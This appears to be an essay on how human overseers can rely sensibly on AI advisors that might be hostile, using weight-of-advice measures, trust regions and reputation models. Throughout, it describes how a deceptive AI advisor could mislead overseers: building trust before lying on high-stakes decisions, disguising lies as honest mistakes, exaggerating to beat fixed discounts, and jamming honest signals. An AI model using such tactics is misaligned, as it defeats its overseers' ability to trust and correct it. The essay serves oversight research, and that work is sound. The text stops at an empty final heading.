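# Measuring calibrated reliance on AI advisors that might be adversarial

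## Judges, advisors and the chance of being misled

Calibrated reliance means giving advice as much weight as the evidence about the advice and its source can justify. Psychologists have spent about thirty years developing ways to measure how much weight people give to advice, and their methods also apply to people who oversee AI systems. The difficult case is advice that the overseer cannot check, from a system that might be trying to mislead her.

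Suppose an AI system that helps an electricity company plan its grid recommends running a transmission line at 140 megawatts, when the company's engineer would have said 100. She can follow parts of the system's reasoning, but the full calculation draws on weather models and thousands of sensor readings, and redoing it would take a month, which is longer than she has. If she rejects a correct recommendation, the company wastes capacity it needs, but if she accepts a wrong one, the line may fail. The recommendation could be wrong because the system made a mistake or because it is deliberately misleading her.

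### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists have studied people who make decisions with an advisor's help since the 1990s, though without an advisor who tries to steer them. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the design that most of these studies use. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains why it was needed. Research on group decisions dealt mostly with groups of equals, and research on individual decisions left other people out, so neither fitted the ordinary situation in which someone listens to a doctor or a lawyer and then decides alone. In the design, a judge makes the final decision after receiving an answer or a recommendation from an advisor, who has no vote.

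In a typical experiment, the judge gets a question, such as the distance between two cities, and writes down an estimate before seeing any advice. She then sees the advisor's estimate and answers again. She can keep her first number, switch to the advisor's, or choose one in between. She usually answers several questions with the same advisor, and some experimenters pay her for accuracy. Experimenters need the first estimate to tell a judge who changed her mind from one who already agreed with the advisor.

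With three numbers in hand, the researcher can compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the engineer starts at 100 megawatts, the system advises 140, and she settles on 112. She has moved 12 of the 40 megawatts that separated her from the system, so the weight is 12/40, or 0.30. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) reports that judges typically give a weight close to hers. The formula works only when the estimates and advice are numbers. Where the judge can only accept or reject the advice, researchers count how often her final decision matches it, but Treffenstädt points out that this measure is coarse unless it covers many decisions.

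A weight of 0.30 is too low by the usual benchmark of 0.50. The average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than a single one, because one person's error partly offsets the other's, so a judge who knows nothing special about the advisor does well to weight the two estimates equally. But Bailey and colleagues say that averaging helps "if the advice is well-intentioned". Most of the difficulty with an AI advisor that might be adversarial is that the judge doesn't know whether its advice meets this condition.

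### Four bad advisors with the same average error

Suppose the engineer records the system's estimates for ten transmission lines and compares them with the true capacities, which she learns later. The system misses by 10 megawatts on average. That average isn't enough to determine how much weight she should give its next estimate, because at least four different advisors could have produced the same record.

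An incompetent advisor misses by 10 megawatts on average, but unpredictably, by 2 on one line and 19 on the next, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. She can't correct any single report, but averaging works with this kind of advisor, so she can blend each report with her own estimate, giving more weight to whichever is usually closer to the truth.

An advisor's estimates might always be 10 too high, perhaps because of a badly set sensor or because the advisor's maker profits when lines carry more. If she averages such an estimate with her own, half the bias ends up in her final answer. She should instead subtract 10 from the advisor's estimate and adopt the result in full.

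Another advisor always misleads. Suppose the ten lines are of two types, with true capacities of 95 and 105 megawatts. This advisor reports 105 when the truth is 95, and 95 when the truth is 105, so it too is off by 10 every time. Once she spots the rule, she can swap the numbers and never be wrong again. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare such a source to an instrument with the ends of its scale mixed up, which reads "hot" when it is cold. A consistent liar's answers still depend on the truth, unlike those of a source that answers at random. The difference is clearest with yes-or-no questions. If "yes" and "no" are equally often the right answer, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, while one that is wrong half the time is useless.

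The last advisor misleads only when it benefits from doing so. It gives the exact capacity of eight lines and overstates the other two by 50 megawatts, because an overload on those two would cause the damage it wants. Its average miss is again 10 megawatts. Blending, subtracting and reversing all fail against it. She can trust it where it has nothing to gain by misleading her, and elsewhere find an independent check or do without its advice. That requires some idea of what the advisor wants, which she can't get from its past errors. Worse, if only the eight harmless lines have come up so far, this advisor has the best record of the four.

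With real advisors, the judge isn't told which kind she faces, so she has to work that out along with the answer. Merdes and colleagues compare two mathematical models of someone doing both at once. In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Erik Olsson's model allows the whole range from perfect reliability through randomness to consistent lying. A person who reasons as Olsson's model describes can mistake an honest source for a liar, and she then treats every true report as evidence for the opposite. If systematic liars are rare, leaving them out of the model may make a person's beliefs more accurate.

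That is a reasonable argument for presuming honesty, but how far it applies depends on how rare liars are. It is also of little use for judging an advisor that lies only when it benefits from lying, because in both models a source's reliability is the same whatever is at stake.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. In 2004 Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals in an uncertain situation that leaves her vulnerable. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors, such as time pressure, also affect it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and someone short of time may rely on a system she doesn't much trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about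 the system that gave it.

The weight of advice at least measures what the engineer does with the system's advice. Asking her how much she trusts the system is a poor way to find that out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on the system appropriately.

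People can rely on advice too much or too little. Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes, despite having the knowledge to act differently. It also cites the lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See mention operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called these two errors misuse and disuse.

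Whether reliance is calibrated depends on what the judge had to go on at the time, while over-reliance and under-reliance depend on what turns out to be true. A judge can therefore be well calibrated and still over-rely. Suppose the engineer knows that an honest system is right 95 times in 100, knows her own guesses are worse, and can't tell which five answers are wrong. Following the system every time is the best she can do, and she will over-rely five times. If she instead rejects a recommendation on a whim and happens to be right, her reliance is still badly calibrated, even though the outcome is fine.

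Raees and Papangelis adopt an existing, stricter definition, on which appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who follows everything a very accurate system recommends is merely complying. This may be impossible for an overseer who can't check the advice. But the definition does identify an important quantity, discrimination, which is how much more often a judge follows correct advice than incorrect advice. A judge with no discrimination can do well with an honest advisor by trusting it about as much as its average accuracy warrants. If the advisor chooses when to mislead her, though, she will be wrong in the cases where errors do the most harm.

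Lee and See distinguish the calibration of trust from its specificity. Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the system can do, and specific when it varies with differences between the system's functions or from one moment to the next. The engineer's trust could match the system's average performance perfectly and still have no specificity, which a selective deceiver could exploit.

### Why the advisors were honest

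The question of how to rely on an AI advisor that might be hostile has three sources, two of which gave little reason to worry about hostility for most of their history.

There is a large body of research on advice between people. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues counted 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 alone, some from laboratories and some from observation inside organizations. Many of the laboratory studies barely involve an advisor. Treffenstädt describes advice that consisted of computer-generated numbers, or of answers from participants in earlier experiments, who mostly didn't know that their answers might be used as advice. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to deceive. The design usefully separated the effect of the advice from the effect of the social encounter, but it also removed the advisor's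 motives from the experiment. However, Bonaccio, in *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, lists the advisor's intentions among the influences that earlier studies had examined, though separately from expertise and confidence.

Research on automation grew up around autopilots, ship navigation and process plants, where the concern was that the machine might fail, not that it might have bad motives. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See borrowed from research on people the idea that trust rests partly on benevolence, meaning that the other party's motives line up with one's own. They saw that this idea fitted machines badly, because "automation lacks intentionality", so they looked instead at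 the purpose that designers give a machine.

That seems right for an autopilot, but when an AI system's behaviour comes out of training, it is uncertain whether the system pursues what its makers intended. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) say that an assistant may pursue goals other than its user's because of deliberate misuse or problems in training. They add that an unreliable or misaligned system does harm only so far as it persuades people to adopt its conclusions or act on its advice. This holds for a system that only advises, though not for one that can act without anyone's agreement, and it is why the judge's behaviour is worth measuring.

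The third source included the possibility of a hostile advisor from the start. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed giving a chess player advice from an "oracle", an AI system that can only send and receive messages and that plays far better than she does. The oracle is randomly assigned to help her win or to make her lose. She knows the odds but not which kind of oracle she has, and the odds are bad enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it. The test is whether she can do better than she would by ignoring it. Researchers have since run games of this kind.

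The proposal explains well why the problem is hard for everyone involved. A hostile oracle that recommended obvious blunders would be easy to detect, so it has to find moves that look strong but turn out badly a few moves later. The friendly oracle also has difficulty earning trust, because the best move may look bizarre to a human player and the hostile oracle could offer any sign of good faith that the friendly one could.

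Several habits that serve a judge well with honest advisors become unsafe once honesty is in doubt. Averaging works because honest errors scatter, but an adversarial advisor chooses which way its errors point. Discounting advice by a fixed fraction doesn't solve this, because the advisor can exaggerate to compensate. If the engineer always moves 30% of the way from her own figure of 100 to the advice, an advisor that wants her at 130 can report 200. This works until the reported number is so absurd that she rejects it. A track record is a fair guide to an honest advisor's future answers on similar questions, but an adversarial advisor may have chosen its past answers for the impression they would make.

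A report is evidence about both the claim and its source. Merdes and colleagues give the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim that they do. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less and, if she had thought the acquaintance highly reliable, to give the claim somewhat more credence too. The engineer who expected 100 and hears 140 faces the same problem. If she knew the advisor was honest, she would only need to question its skill. Here she also needs to estimate the alignment probability, which is the probability that the advisor honestly reports what it believes. Without that estimate, knowing the advisor's skill is of little use to her, because the knowledge that makes an honest advisor worth following also helps a hostile one choose where to mislead her.

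## How much weight an advisor that might be hostile deserves

If the engineer has an estimate of the probability that the system is aligned and some idea of how skilled it is, she can calculate how far a single piece of advice should change her mind. The calculation is easiest when the advice is a yes or no.

### Yes-or-no advice

Suppose she asks the system whether a line can safely carry tomorrow's load. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and either mistake would cost the same. An honest system is right 90% of the time. A hostile system of equal skill works out the answer and reports the opposite, so it is right 10% of the time. If p is the chance that the system is hostile, which makes the alignment probability 1 − p, the advice is right with probability

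0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.9 − 0.8p

On her own, the engineer is right 70% of the time. If p is the chance that the system is hostile, its advice is right with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. When she and the system disagree, she should go with the system only if that probability is above 0.7, which requires p to be below 0.25. At a 10% chance of hostility, the advice is right 82% of the time, so she should defer to it. At 40%, it is right 58% of the time, so she should keep her own answer.

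The limit depends heavily on how often the engineer is right on her own. An engineer who is right 55% of the time could defer to a system with a 43% chance of being hostile, while one who is right 85% of the time should stop deferring once that chance passes 6%.

Disagreement is also a reason for suspicion. If her mistakes are independent of the system's, an honest system contradicts her on 34% of questions and a hostile one on 66%. If she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is hostile, a contradiction should raise that to about 18%. The limit of 0.25 already allows for this. At p = 0.10, the system is still right in about two-thirds of their disagreements.

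When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, the advice is too weak to overturn an answer she is 70% sure of, but it should still change her confidence. At p = 0.40, her confidence should rise to 76% if the system agrees and fall to 63% if it disagrees, which might be low enough for her to send someone to inspect the line. At p = 0.5, the advice is right exactly half the time, so she learns nothing from it.

### Why she can't just do the opposite

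Under the formula, the advice becomes useful again when p is above 0.5, but only if a hostile advisor lies consistently. At p = 0.75 the system is right 30% of the time, so she would be right 70% of the time by doing the opposite of what it recommends. But a hostile advisor that expects her to do this can give her its true answer, as an honest advisor would, and she will then be wrong 90% of the time.

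The hostile advisor can make the advice useless without guessing what she will do. For example, at p = 0.75, it could give the right answer on about 37% of questions, chosen at random. Overall, the advice would then be right 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.37 of the time, which is almost exactly half, so she would gain nothing by following or reversing it. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) describes this as jamming the honest advisor's signal. With two possible answers, a hostile advisor can do this whenever p is 0.5 or more. When p is lower, some of the honest signal gets through even if the hostile advisor lies every time.

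### Advice in numbers

When the advice is a number, the engineer can go part of the way towards it. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out how far she should go if the advisor is honest. They assume that the judge's errors and the advisor's are independent, that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that both follow the normal bell curve. The best weight for the advice is then

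σj² / (σj² + σa²)

where σj and σa are the standard deviations of the judge's errors and the advisor's, roughly the size of a typical miss. If the two are equally good, the weight is 0.50. If the judge's error variance (the square of the standard deviation) is three times the advisor's, it is 0.75. The weight never falls to zero, because even a poor honest estimate contains some information.

Judges seldom know these variances, so Bednarik and Schultze also asked what happens when judges misestimate them. Suppose the advisor is as good as the engineer, but she believes its error variance is three times hers. She gives the advice a weight of 0.25, and by their formula she removes 37.5% of her own error variance, whereas equal weighting would have removed 50%. So if she underweights an honest advisor that is as good as she is, she reduces her error less than she could have but still gets most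 of the benefit.

Now add the possibility of lies. Suppose that with probability p the system takes its honest estimate and moves it by B megawatts, up or down at random. Because the lies go both ways, they leave no average bias for her to subtract. They do add pB² to the average squared error of the advice, so the best weight becomes

σj² / (σj² + σa² + pB²)

If her estimate and the system's both have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and there is a 5% chance that the system's estimate is deliberately off by 60 megawatts, then pB² is 0.05 × 3,600, or 180. This reduces the weight the advice deserves by roughly half, from 0.50 to 100/380, or 0.26.

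If she ignored the possibility that the system might lie and kept averaging, her mean squared error would be 95, hardly better than the 100 she would have without any advice. At a weight of 0.26, it is 74. The size of the lies, B, matters more than their probability, p, because doubling B quadruples the extra term, while doubling p only doubles it.

### Distant advice is more suspicious

A single weight for all advice is still crude, because a report close to the engineer's own estimate is unlikely to be a 60-megawatt lie. The gap between her estimate and an honest system's advice has a standard deviation of about 14 megawatts, so gaps of 40 are rare and gaps of 60 almost never happen, whereas a gap near 60 is normal when the system lies. She can therefore use the gap to work out the chance that a report is a lie. The table shows this chance for the numbers above, along with the weight she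 should give the report if she averages honest reports with her own estimate and ignores lies.

| Gap between her estimate and the advice | Chance that the advice is a lie | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | under 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 30 megawatts | 3% | 0.49 |
| 40 megawatts | 35% | 0.33 |
| 50 megawatts | 91% | 0.04 |
| 60 megawatts | 99.5% | 0.00 |

On these assumptions the engineer who gave a weight of 0.30 to advice 40 megawatts from her own estimate was nearly right.

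Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a general account of this kind of reasoning. Someone who gets a text from a relative asking for money may worry about the relative, but the same text from an acquaintance looks like a scam, because an acquaintance would so rarely send it. In their model, a person thinks a message probably comes from its stated source but may come from some other process. Her trust in the source rises if the source was more likely than the alternative to produce that message, and falls if it was less likely.

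This reasoning is only as reliable as the judge's own estimate. If the engineer is 50 megawatts out without realising it, and an honest system gives her the right figure, she will conclude that it is almost certainly lying and barely change her estimate. She therefore loses the most when she most needs advice. Merdes and colleagues point out that in Olsson's model, too, a listener's prior beliefs can make her mistake an honest source for a liar.

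A hostile advisor can also plan around whatever rule the engineer uses. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the advisor anticipates how a decision maker will combine her sources, and adjusts its recommendation for what she already believes and what her own AI assistant is likely to tell her. If the engineer gives an advisor a fixed weight, it can move her as far as it likes by exaggerating more. If she uses the table instead, it can move her by at most about 16 megawatts, which it does by reporting a figure about 35 megawatts from her own estimate.

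That is a much better limit, but the table is based on lies of 60 megawatts. An advisor that has seen the table will switch to smaller lies. She will then need a new table, and the advisor will adjust again.

### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin look for a rule for using an advisor's report that still works when a hostile advisor knows the rule. In their model, a judge has some information of her own and gets a report from an advisor with other information. With a known probability, the advisor honestly reports what it believes. Otherwise, it can report anything. They want the rule that gives the judge the best average result if a dishonest advisor always sends the report that hurts her most.

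They prove that the best rule always uses a set of reports called the trust region. The judge takes reports inside it at face value and combines them with her own information in the normal way. If a report falls outside it, she acts as though the advisor had given the closest report inside, meaning the one she would lose least by acting on if the actual report were true. An extreme report therefore still influences her, but no more than a report at the edge of the region would.

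The judge can fully trust a moderate report, even when the advisor might be hostile, because only an honest advisor would send one. A hostile advisor does the most damage by pushing her towards whichever end of the region is further from the truth, so its reports are all extreme. An extreme report could come from either kind of advisor, so the edge of the region is set at the belief the judge should hold after allowing for both possibilities.

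Their main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs more tests. The doctor has formed a view from an interview, and an AI system reports the probability that the patient is sick after analysing, say, an X-ray. Sick and healthy are initially equally likely, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If the system's alignment probability is 99%, the doctor should trust reports between 0.08 and 0.92 under their formula. The range narrows to 0.17 to 0.83 at 95%, and to 0.36 to 0.64 at 75%. At 50% or below, she should ignore the system.

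Suppose the system reports a 99% chance that the patient is sick, while the doctor would have said 30% from the interview alone. If she trusted the system completely, she would put the chance at 98% and order the tests. With an alignment probability of 95%, she treats the report as 83%, combines it with her own view to get 67%, and still orders them. With an alignment probability of 75%, she treats the report as 64%, ends up at 43%, and doesn't order them. However confident the system is, she won't order the tests without some support from her own information.

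If missing an illness is worse than ordering needless tests, the whole region moves up, and the doctor accepts more of the system's alarms and fewer of its all-clears.

### How low the alignment probability can go

Under this rule, advice on a question with two possible answers is worth nothing if the system is more likely to be hostile than honest. Advice can also be worthless when the system is more likely to be honest, if the judge has only two actions to choose from and no other information to combine with the report. She should then trust either every report or none, and Dworczak and Smolin give a formula for the point where she should switch.

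In the yes-or-no example, an honest system would back the engineer's answer on 66 of 100 questions and be right on 63 of them, so sticking with her answer gives a net gain of 60 right answers. It would contradict her on the other 34 and be right on 27, so switching gives a net gain of 20. The formula divides the larger gain by the sum of the two, 60/80, so she needs an alignment probability above 75%. This is the same limit as p below 0.25, although the earlier calculation covered only a hostile system that always reports the opposite of what it believes.

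Advice can be useful at much lower alignment probabilities when there are many possible answers. Suppose one of ten lines has a fault, each line is equally likely to be the faulty one, and an honest system knows which it is. A hostile system could make the advice worthless only by bringing the chance that the named line is faulty down to 10%, the same as for a line picked at random. It can't do this if the alignment probability is 15%, because the chance that the system is honest already makes the named line faulty at least 15% of the time. An inspector should therefore check that line first, even though the system is probably hostile.

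Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold always lies between 1/2 and 1/n, where n is the number of possible answers. Its value depends on what the advisor knows, and in one of their examples it is 1/2 for every n. The judge also needs enough options to make use of weak advice. For example, an engineer would need to be able to inspect the lines in any order, rather than only approve or reject a single plan.

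### What the rule takes for granted

Nobody knows the alignment probability of a real AI system, but for a single decision an average estimate is enough. The average result under Dworczak and Smolin's rule is a weighted sum of the honest case and the worst case, so an engineer who thinks the alignment probability could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, with an average of 95%, should act as if it were 95%. She does need a reasonable average, because a small error can matter. Raising it from 95% to 99% raises the highest report the doctor should take at face value from 0.83 to 0.92. The model includes no method for estimating the alignment probability. It also covers only one decision, so it doesn't deal with an advisor that behaves well for a while to raise the judge's estimate.

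Dworczak and Smolin say they make the deliberately cautious assumption that a misaligned advisor does as much harm as it can because the judge can't rule out any particular behaviour. They don't necessarily expect misaligned AI to be out to hurt her. If she knows more about what the advisor wants, she can do better. Noor and Yang describe a strategic sender who always gives the same answer, the one it wants people to believe. Suppose a hostile system wants lines overloaded and therefore always calls them safe, while an honest one is right 90% of the time. Even if the system is as likely to be hostile as honest, which made the advice worthless earlier, any warning that a line is unsafe must have come from an honest system and is right 90% of the time. A report that the line is safe is right only 63% of the time. The engineer should therefore act on every warning, which she would have ignored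 under the worst-case assumption, and keep to her own judgement when the system says a line is safe.

The judge also has to know how often an honest advisor would make each kind of report. An honest but overconfident system will make many extreme reports, which she may mistake for hostility. She should also keep her own information from the advisor, since in this model she never gains by revealing it. This suggests that an overseer should write down her first estimate where the AI system can't see it.

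Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, assume that the judge knows much less. She checks the AI system's claims against some reliable statistics. In their example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. The system is given information about a trait that 40% of patients have, and the treatment helps exactly those patients. A misaligned system reports that the treatment helps none of them and two-thirds of everyone else. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim matches the known success rate. A doctor who believes this report will treat the 60% of patients without the trait, and the treatment will help none of them.

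Since the check can't catch this lie, Fudenberg and Liang suggest limiting how much the system can affect. If most people don't need the treatment and the system can single out only 1% of patients, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. In a later version of the paper, *Friend or Foe* (2026), they let the doctor fix in advance how many patients in each group will get the treatment, so the system only chooses which ones. A cautious doctor should use the system first in groups where the treatment works about half the time, because that is where her own information gives her the least reason to decide either way. Likewise, in the yes-or-no example, the engineer who was little better than chance could tolerate the most hostility.

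Both approaches limit how far advice can change what the judge does, without requiring her to detect a lie. Dworczak and Smolin recommend setting the limits before the advice arrives. A recommendation outside those limits could trigger further tests or a second opinion, so the judge wouldn't have to decide case by case how much she trusts the system.

### When discounting is reasonable

The conclusion that people give advice too little weight depends on the advice being honest. By the usual standard, as Morin, Jacquet and colleagues state it in *Social information use and social information waste*, other people's opinions deserve equal weight "absent suspicions of deceptive intent or noisy transmission". If the engineer and the system are equally skilled, each with an error standard deviation of 10 megawatts, a weight of 0.30 on the system's advice is right when about 4% of its reports are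 60-megawatt lies, or about 15% are 30-megawatt lies.

Noor and Yang make a similar point about beliefs in general. Someone who seems to respond too little to evidence may be reasoning correctly but doubting its source. They propose testing for this by making a message rarer without changing which answer it favours. A person who fully trusts the source should draw the same conclusion as before, while a person with doubts may not. They also cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were less than completely confident in what they had been told about their information.

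Jaquiery's *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* used simulated evolution to test whether doubting advice could be sensible even for people who are seldom deceived. Each simulation had 1,000 agents and ran for 100 generations. In every generation, each agent made 60 estimates and combined each one with another agent's advice, using a fixed weight. Agents with smaller errors were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited the weight, with a 1% chance of a small mutation. The agents never learned the right answers and couldn't tell good advisors from bad ones.

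When all the advice was honest, the best policy was to weight the two estimates equally, and the population settled on this in longer runs. When advisors occasionally gave extreme advice in the wrong direction, the agents soon evolved to rely more on themselves. With only 0.6 to 0.9% of advice misleading, agents gave their own estimates an average weight of 70 to 80%, about the same as people do in experiments. Most agents in these populations never received misleading advice, but they had inherited a caution that slightly reduced accuracy on most decisions and occasionally prevented a very large error.

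The result depends on how extreme the lies were. Jaquiery acknowledges that people might notice lies this extreme in real life, but the simulated agents could not, because they never considered whether advice was plausible. More believable lies would have to be more common to have the same effect. Jaquiery also describes the lies as adding three standard deviations of the advisor's error, but by the formula above, lies of that size in 0.9% of reports would lower the weight of advice only from 0.50 to 0.48. Lowering the weight to between 0.20 and 0.30 would require lies of around 15 to 18 standard deviations. Either the simulated lies were larger than the description suggests, or something else in the simulation added to the effect. The simulations therefore support the idea that rare, disastrous advice can make discounting worthwhile, but the figure of 0.6 to 0.9% is a poor guide to how rare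 it can be.

In Jaquiery's other simulations, discounting also evolved when advice was honest but less accurate than the agents' own estimates, and when agents differed in how strongly they expressed the same degree of confidence. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery suggests that evolution and culture may have led people to assume by default that their own information is more reliable, an assumption that experience within a single experiment doesn't change. On this view, participants' caution in the laboratory is suited to life outside it.

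In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan give some direct evidence that people use advice less when others have a reason to lie. Pairs of players answered the same questions online, and a competitive incentive encouraged dishonest advice and made advice less influential. But fear of deception can't easily explain all underuse of social information, because Morin and colleagues found that people also make too little use of what they can learn by watching others' choices, when nobody is trying to tell them anything. In one experiment, 20 of 55 participants never looked at free information about other players' choices, although following it would have improved their decisions.

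Another defence of discounting is that people who think they know more than others should give others' opinions less weight, and should take disagreement as a sign that the other person is unreliable. Morin and colleagues object that a model of this kind, by Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman, doesn't explain why people would think they know more than a random stranger about something neither has studied.

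## Advisors that earn trust before they mislead

Dworczak and Smolin's trust region limits the damage that one piece of advice can do. An engineer who consults the same system every day also has a record of how its earlier answers turned out. But a hostile advisor that knows about this record can give right answers just to improve it.

### Imitating a friend

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a decision maker who must choose whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown. That person can only show he is reliable by behaving reliably, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, which an enemy can also do. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the enemy in Sobel's model as wanting the opposite of what the decision maker wants, and as sometimes telling the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it.

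Sobel uses the same theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. Someone has a reason to behave well, whatever his motives, as long as future trust is worth more to him than a betrayal today. These arrangements are most likely to fail when one decision matters far more than the rest, because a single betrayal can then be worth more than all the trust it would destroy.

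### Ten right answers

Take the engineer who is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. She knows nothing about a new system, so she starts with what statisticians call a Beta(1,1) belief, in which every reliability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After s right answers and f wrong ones, she should expect the next answer to be right with probability

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

After two right answers, her estimate of the system's accuracy is 3/4, or 75%, which is higher than her own 70%, so she starts following the system. After ten, it is 11/12, or 92%.

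Suppose a right decision on each of these ten questions was worth one unit to her, a right decision on the eleventh is worth 20, and a wrong decision on any of them is worth nothing. She calculates that following the system on the eleventh is worth 20 × 11/12, or 18.3 units on average, compared with 14 if she decides alone, so she follows it.

Now suppose the system was hostile and waiting for this question. If it is as skilled as its record suggests and gives the opposite of its best answer, it is right only one time in twelve. Following it is then worth 1.7 units instead of the 14 she would expect on her own, a loss of 12.3. Following it on questions three to ten gave her eight right answers, where she would have expected 5.6 on her own, but she still ends up about ten units worse off than if she had never had the system.

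Her formula assumes that the advisor's reliability is fixed, which isn't true of one that is waiting to mislead her. Ten right answers are good evidence of skill, but an equally skilled hostile system would have given them too. If she thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance that the advisor was hostile, she should still think so. The record could even make her more suspicious if she expects a hostile system to get all ten right but thinks an honest one is equally likely to have any level of skill. Ten right answers are then eleven times as likely from the hostile system, and her 5% should rise to 37%.

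If the chance that the system is waiting is 5%, following it on the eleventh question still gains 3.5 units on average. Following it stops being worthwhile when that chance passes 26%.

### Tying trust to stakes

The 26% limit is the same whether the eleventh decision is worth one unit or a thousand, because the stakes multiply her possible gain and her possible loss equally. Stakes still matter because she can use them to predict when a hostile advisor is likely to lie. If the advisor is waiting for a large decision before it lies, she can safely follow it on small ones, so it makes sense for her to trust the same system more when the stakes are low than when they are high.

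A simple way to do this is to weight each past answer by its stakes relative to those of the current decision. Ten one-unit answers then count as half an answer when the decision is worth 20 units, and the formula gives 1.5/2.5, or 60%. That is below 70%, so she decides alone and expects 14 units whatever the system's motives. This is 4.3 units less than she would expect from following the system if it is honest, and 12.3 more if it was waiting to mislead her.

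A patient enemy can get around the rule by giving 27 right answers on small questions before the large one. She would gain about 7.5 units from those answers and then lose about 13. A stricter rule is never to risk more on one piece of advice than she has already gained by following the advisor. She could lose 14 units to a lie on the 20-unit decision, and she gains an average of 0.3 from each right answer she follows, so the system would first need to give her 47 right answers. A single betrayal would then leave her no worse off on average than if she had never had the system. But an honest system would have to wait just as long before it could help with a large decision.

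If a hostile advisor knows her rule, she may also need to be unpredictable. Suppose the system knows every right answer and has a 40% chance of being hostile, and she will ask it one question worth 1 unit and then another worth 20. If every hostile system waited until the second question to lie, she should ignore its advice on that question. But if she always ignored that advice, a hostile system would gain nothing by waiting and would lie on the first question instead. A system that answered the first question correctly would then be worth following on the second.

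She can avoid this by following the system's advice on the second question only some of the time. If the system lies on the first question, she loses 0.7 units and the system is exposed. If it waits, it must first give her a true answer, which gains her 0.3 units, for a chance to make her lose 14 on the second question. If she follows its advice on the second question with probability p, lying immediately and waiting are equally good for the system when 0.7 = 14p − 0.3, which makes p about 7%. If the second question were worth only two units, p would be 71%. When hostility is this likely, her reliance on the large question should therefore be inversely proportional to the stakes. If the chance of hostility is below 30%, she does better by always following the advice.

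People don't seem to be very careful with advisors who have told the truth so far. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) studied a repeated game with one especially important round. About a quarter of the time, hostile advisors told the truth until that round and then lied, which earned them more than the other strategies observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no caution when the important round came.

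### Lies that look like mistakes

Honest advisors also make mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that an advisor is hostile. The engineer's formula counts a deliberate lie the same as an honest mistake. After the eleventh question, the system has ten right answers and one wrong, so she gives its next answer an 11/13 (85%) chance of being right and keeps following its advice. A system that always knows the answer could indefinitely repeat a cycle of ten true answers on small questions and one lie on a large one. Its accuracy would settle at 91%, and she would lose an average of 11 units per cycle.

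Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisors with imperfect information, focusing on insiders and financial gurus who can profit from misleading announcements about an asset. Because even an honest announcement can turn out wrong, the public has trouble telling whether a bad forecast was a lie, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone being certain he is dishonest.

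It can take many questions to become even fairly sure that an advisor is hostile. Suppose an honest system is right 90% of the time, and an equally skilled hostile one lies on a quarter of questions, chosen at random. A judge who knows these rates and starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system is hostile needs roughly 30 questions to become 90% sure, if it is in fact hostile. If it lies on one question in ten, she needs about 150. If both systems knew every answer, the first lie would reveal the hostile one, after an average of four questions at the higher rate of lying and ten at the lower. Keeping a separate record for large decisions would help her notice lies that occur only on those decisions, but they are usually rare, so the record would build up slowly.

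Benabou and Laroque conclude that where people can't easily verify honesty, restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary. Such restrictions are meant to remove the profit from lying instead of relying on reputation to prevent it. It is harder to remove what an AI system would gain from lying when its goals are uncertain, although an overseer can still limit what it could achieve through her decisions.

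### When an honest advisor shades the truth

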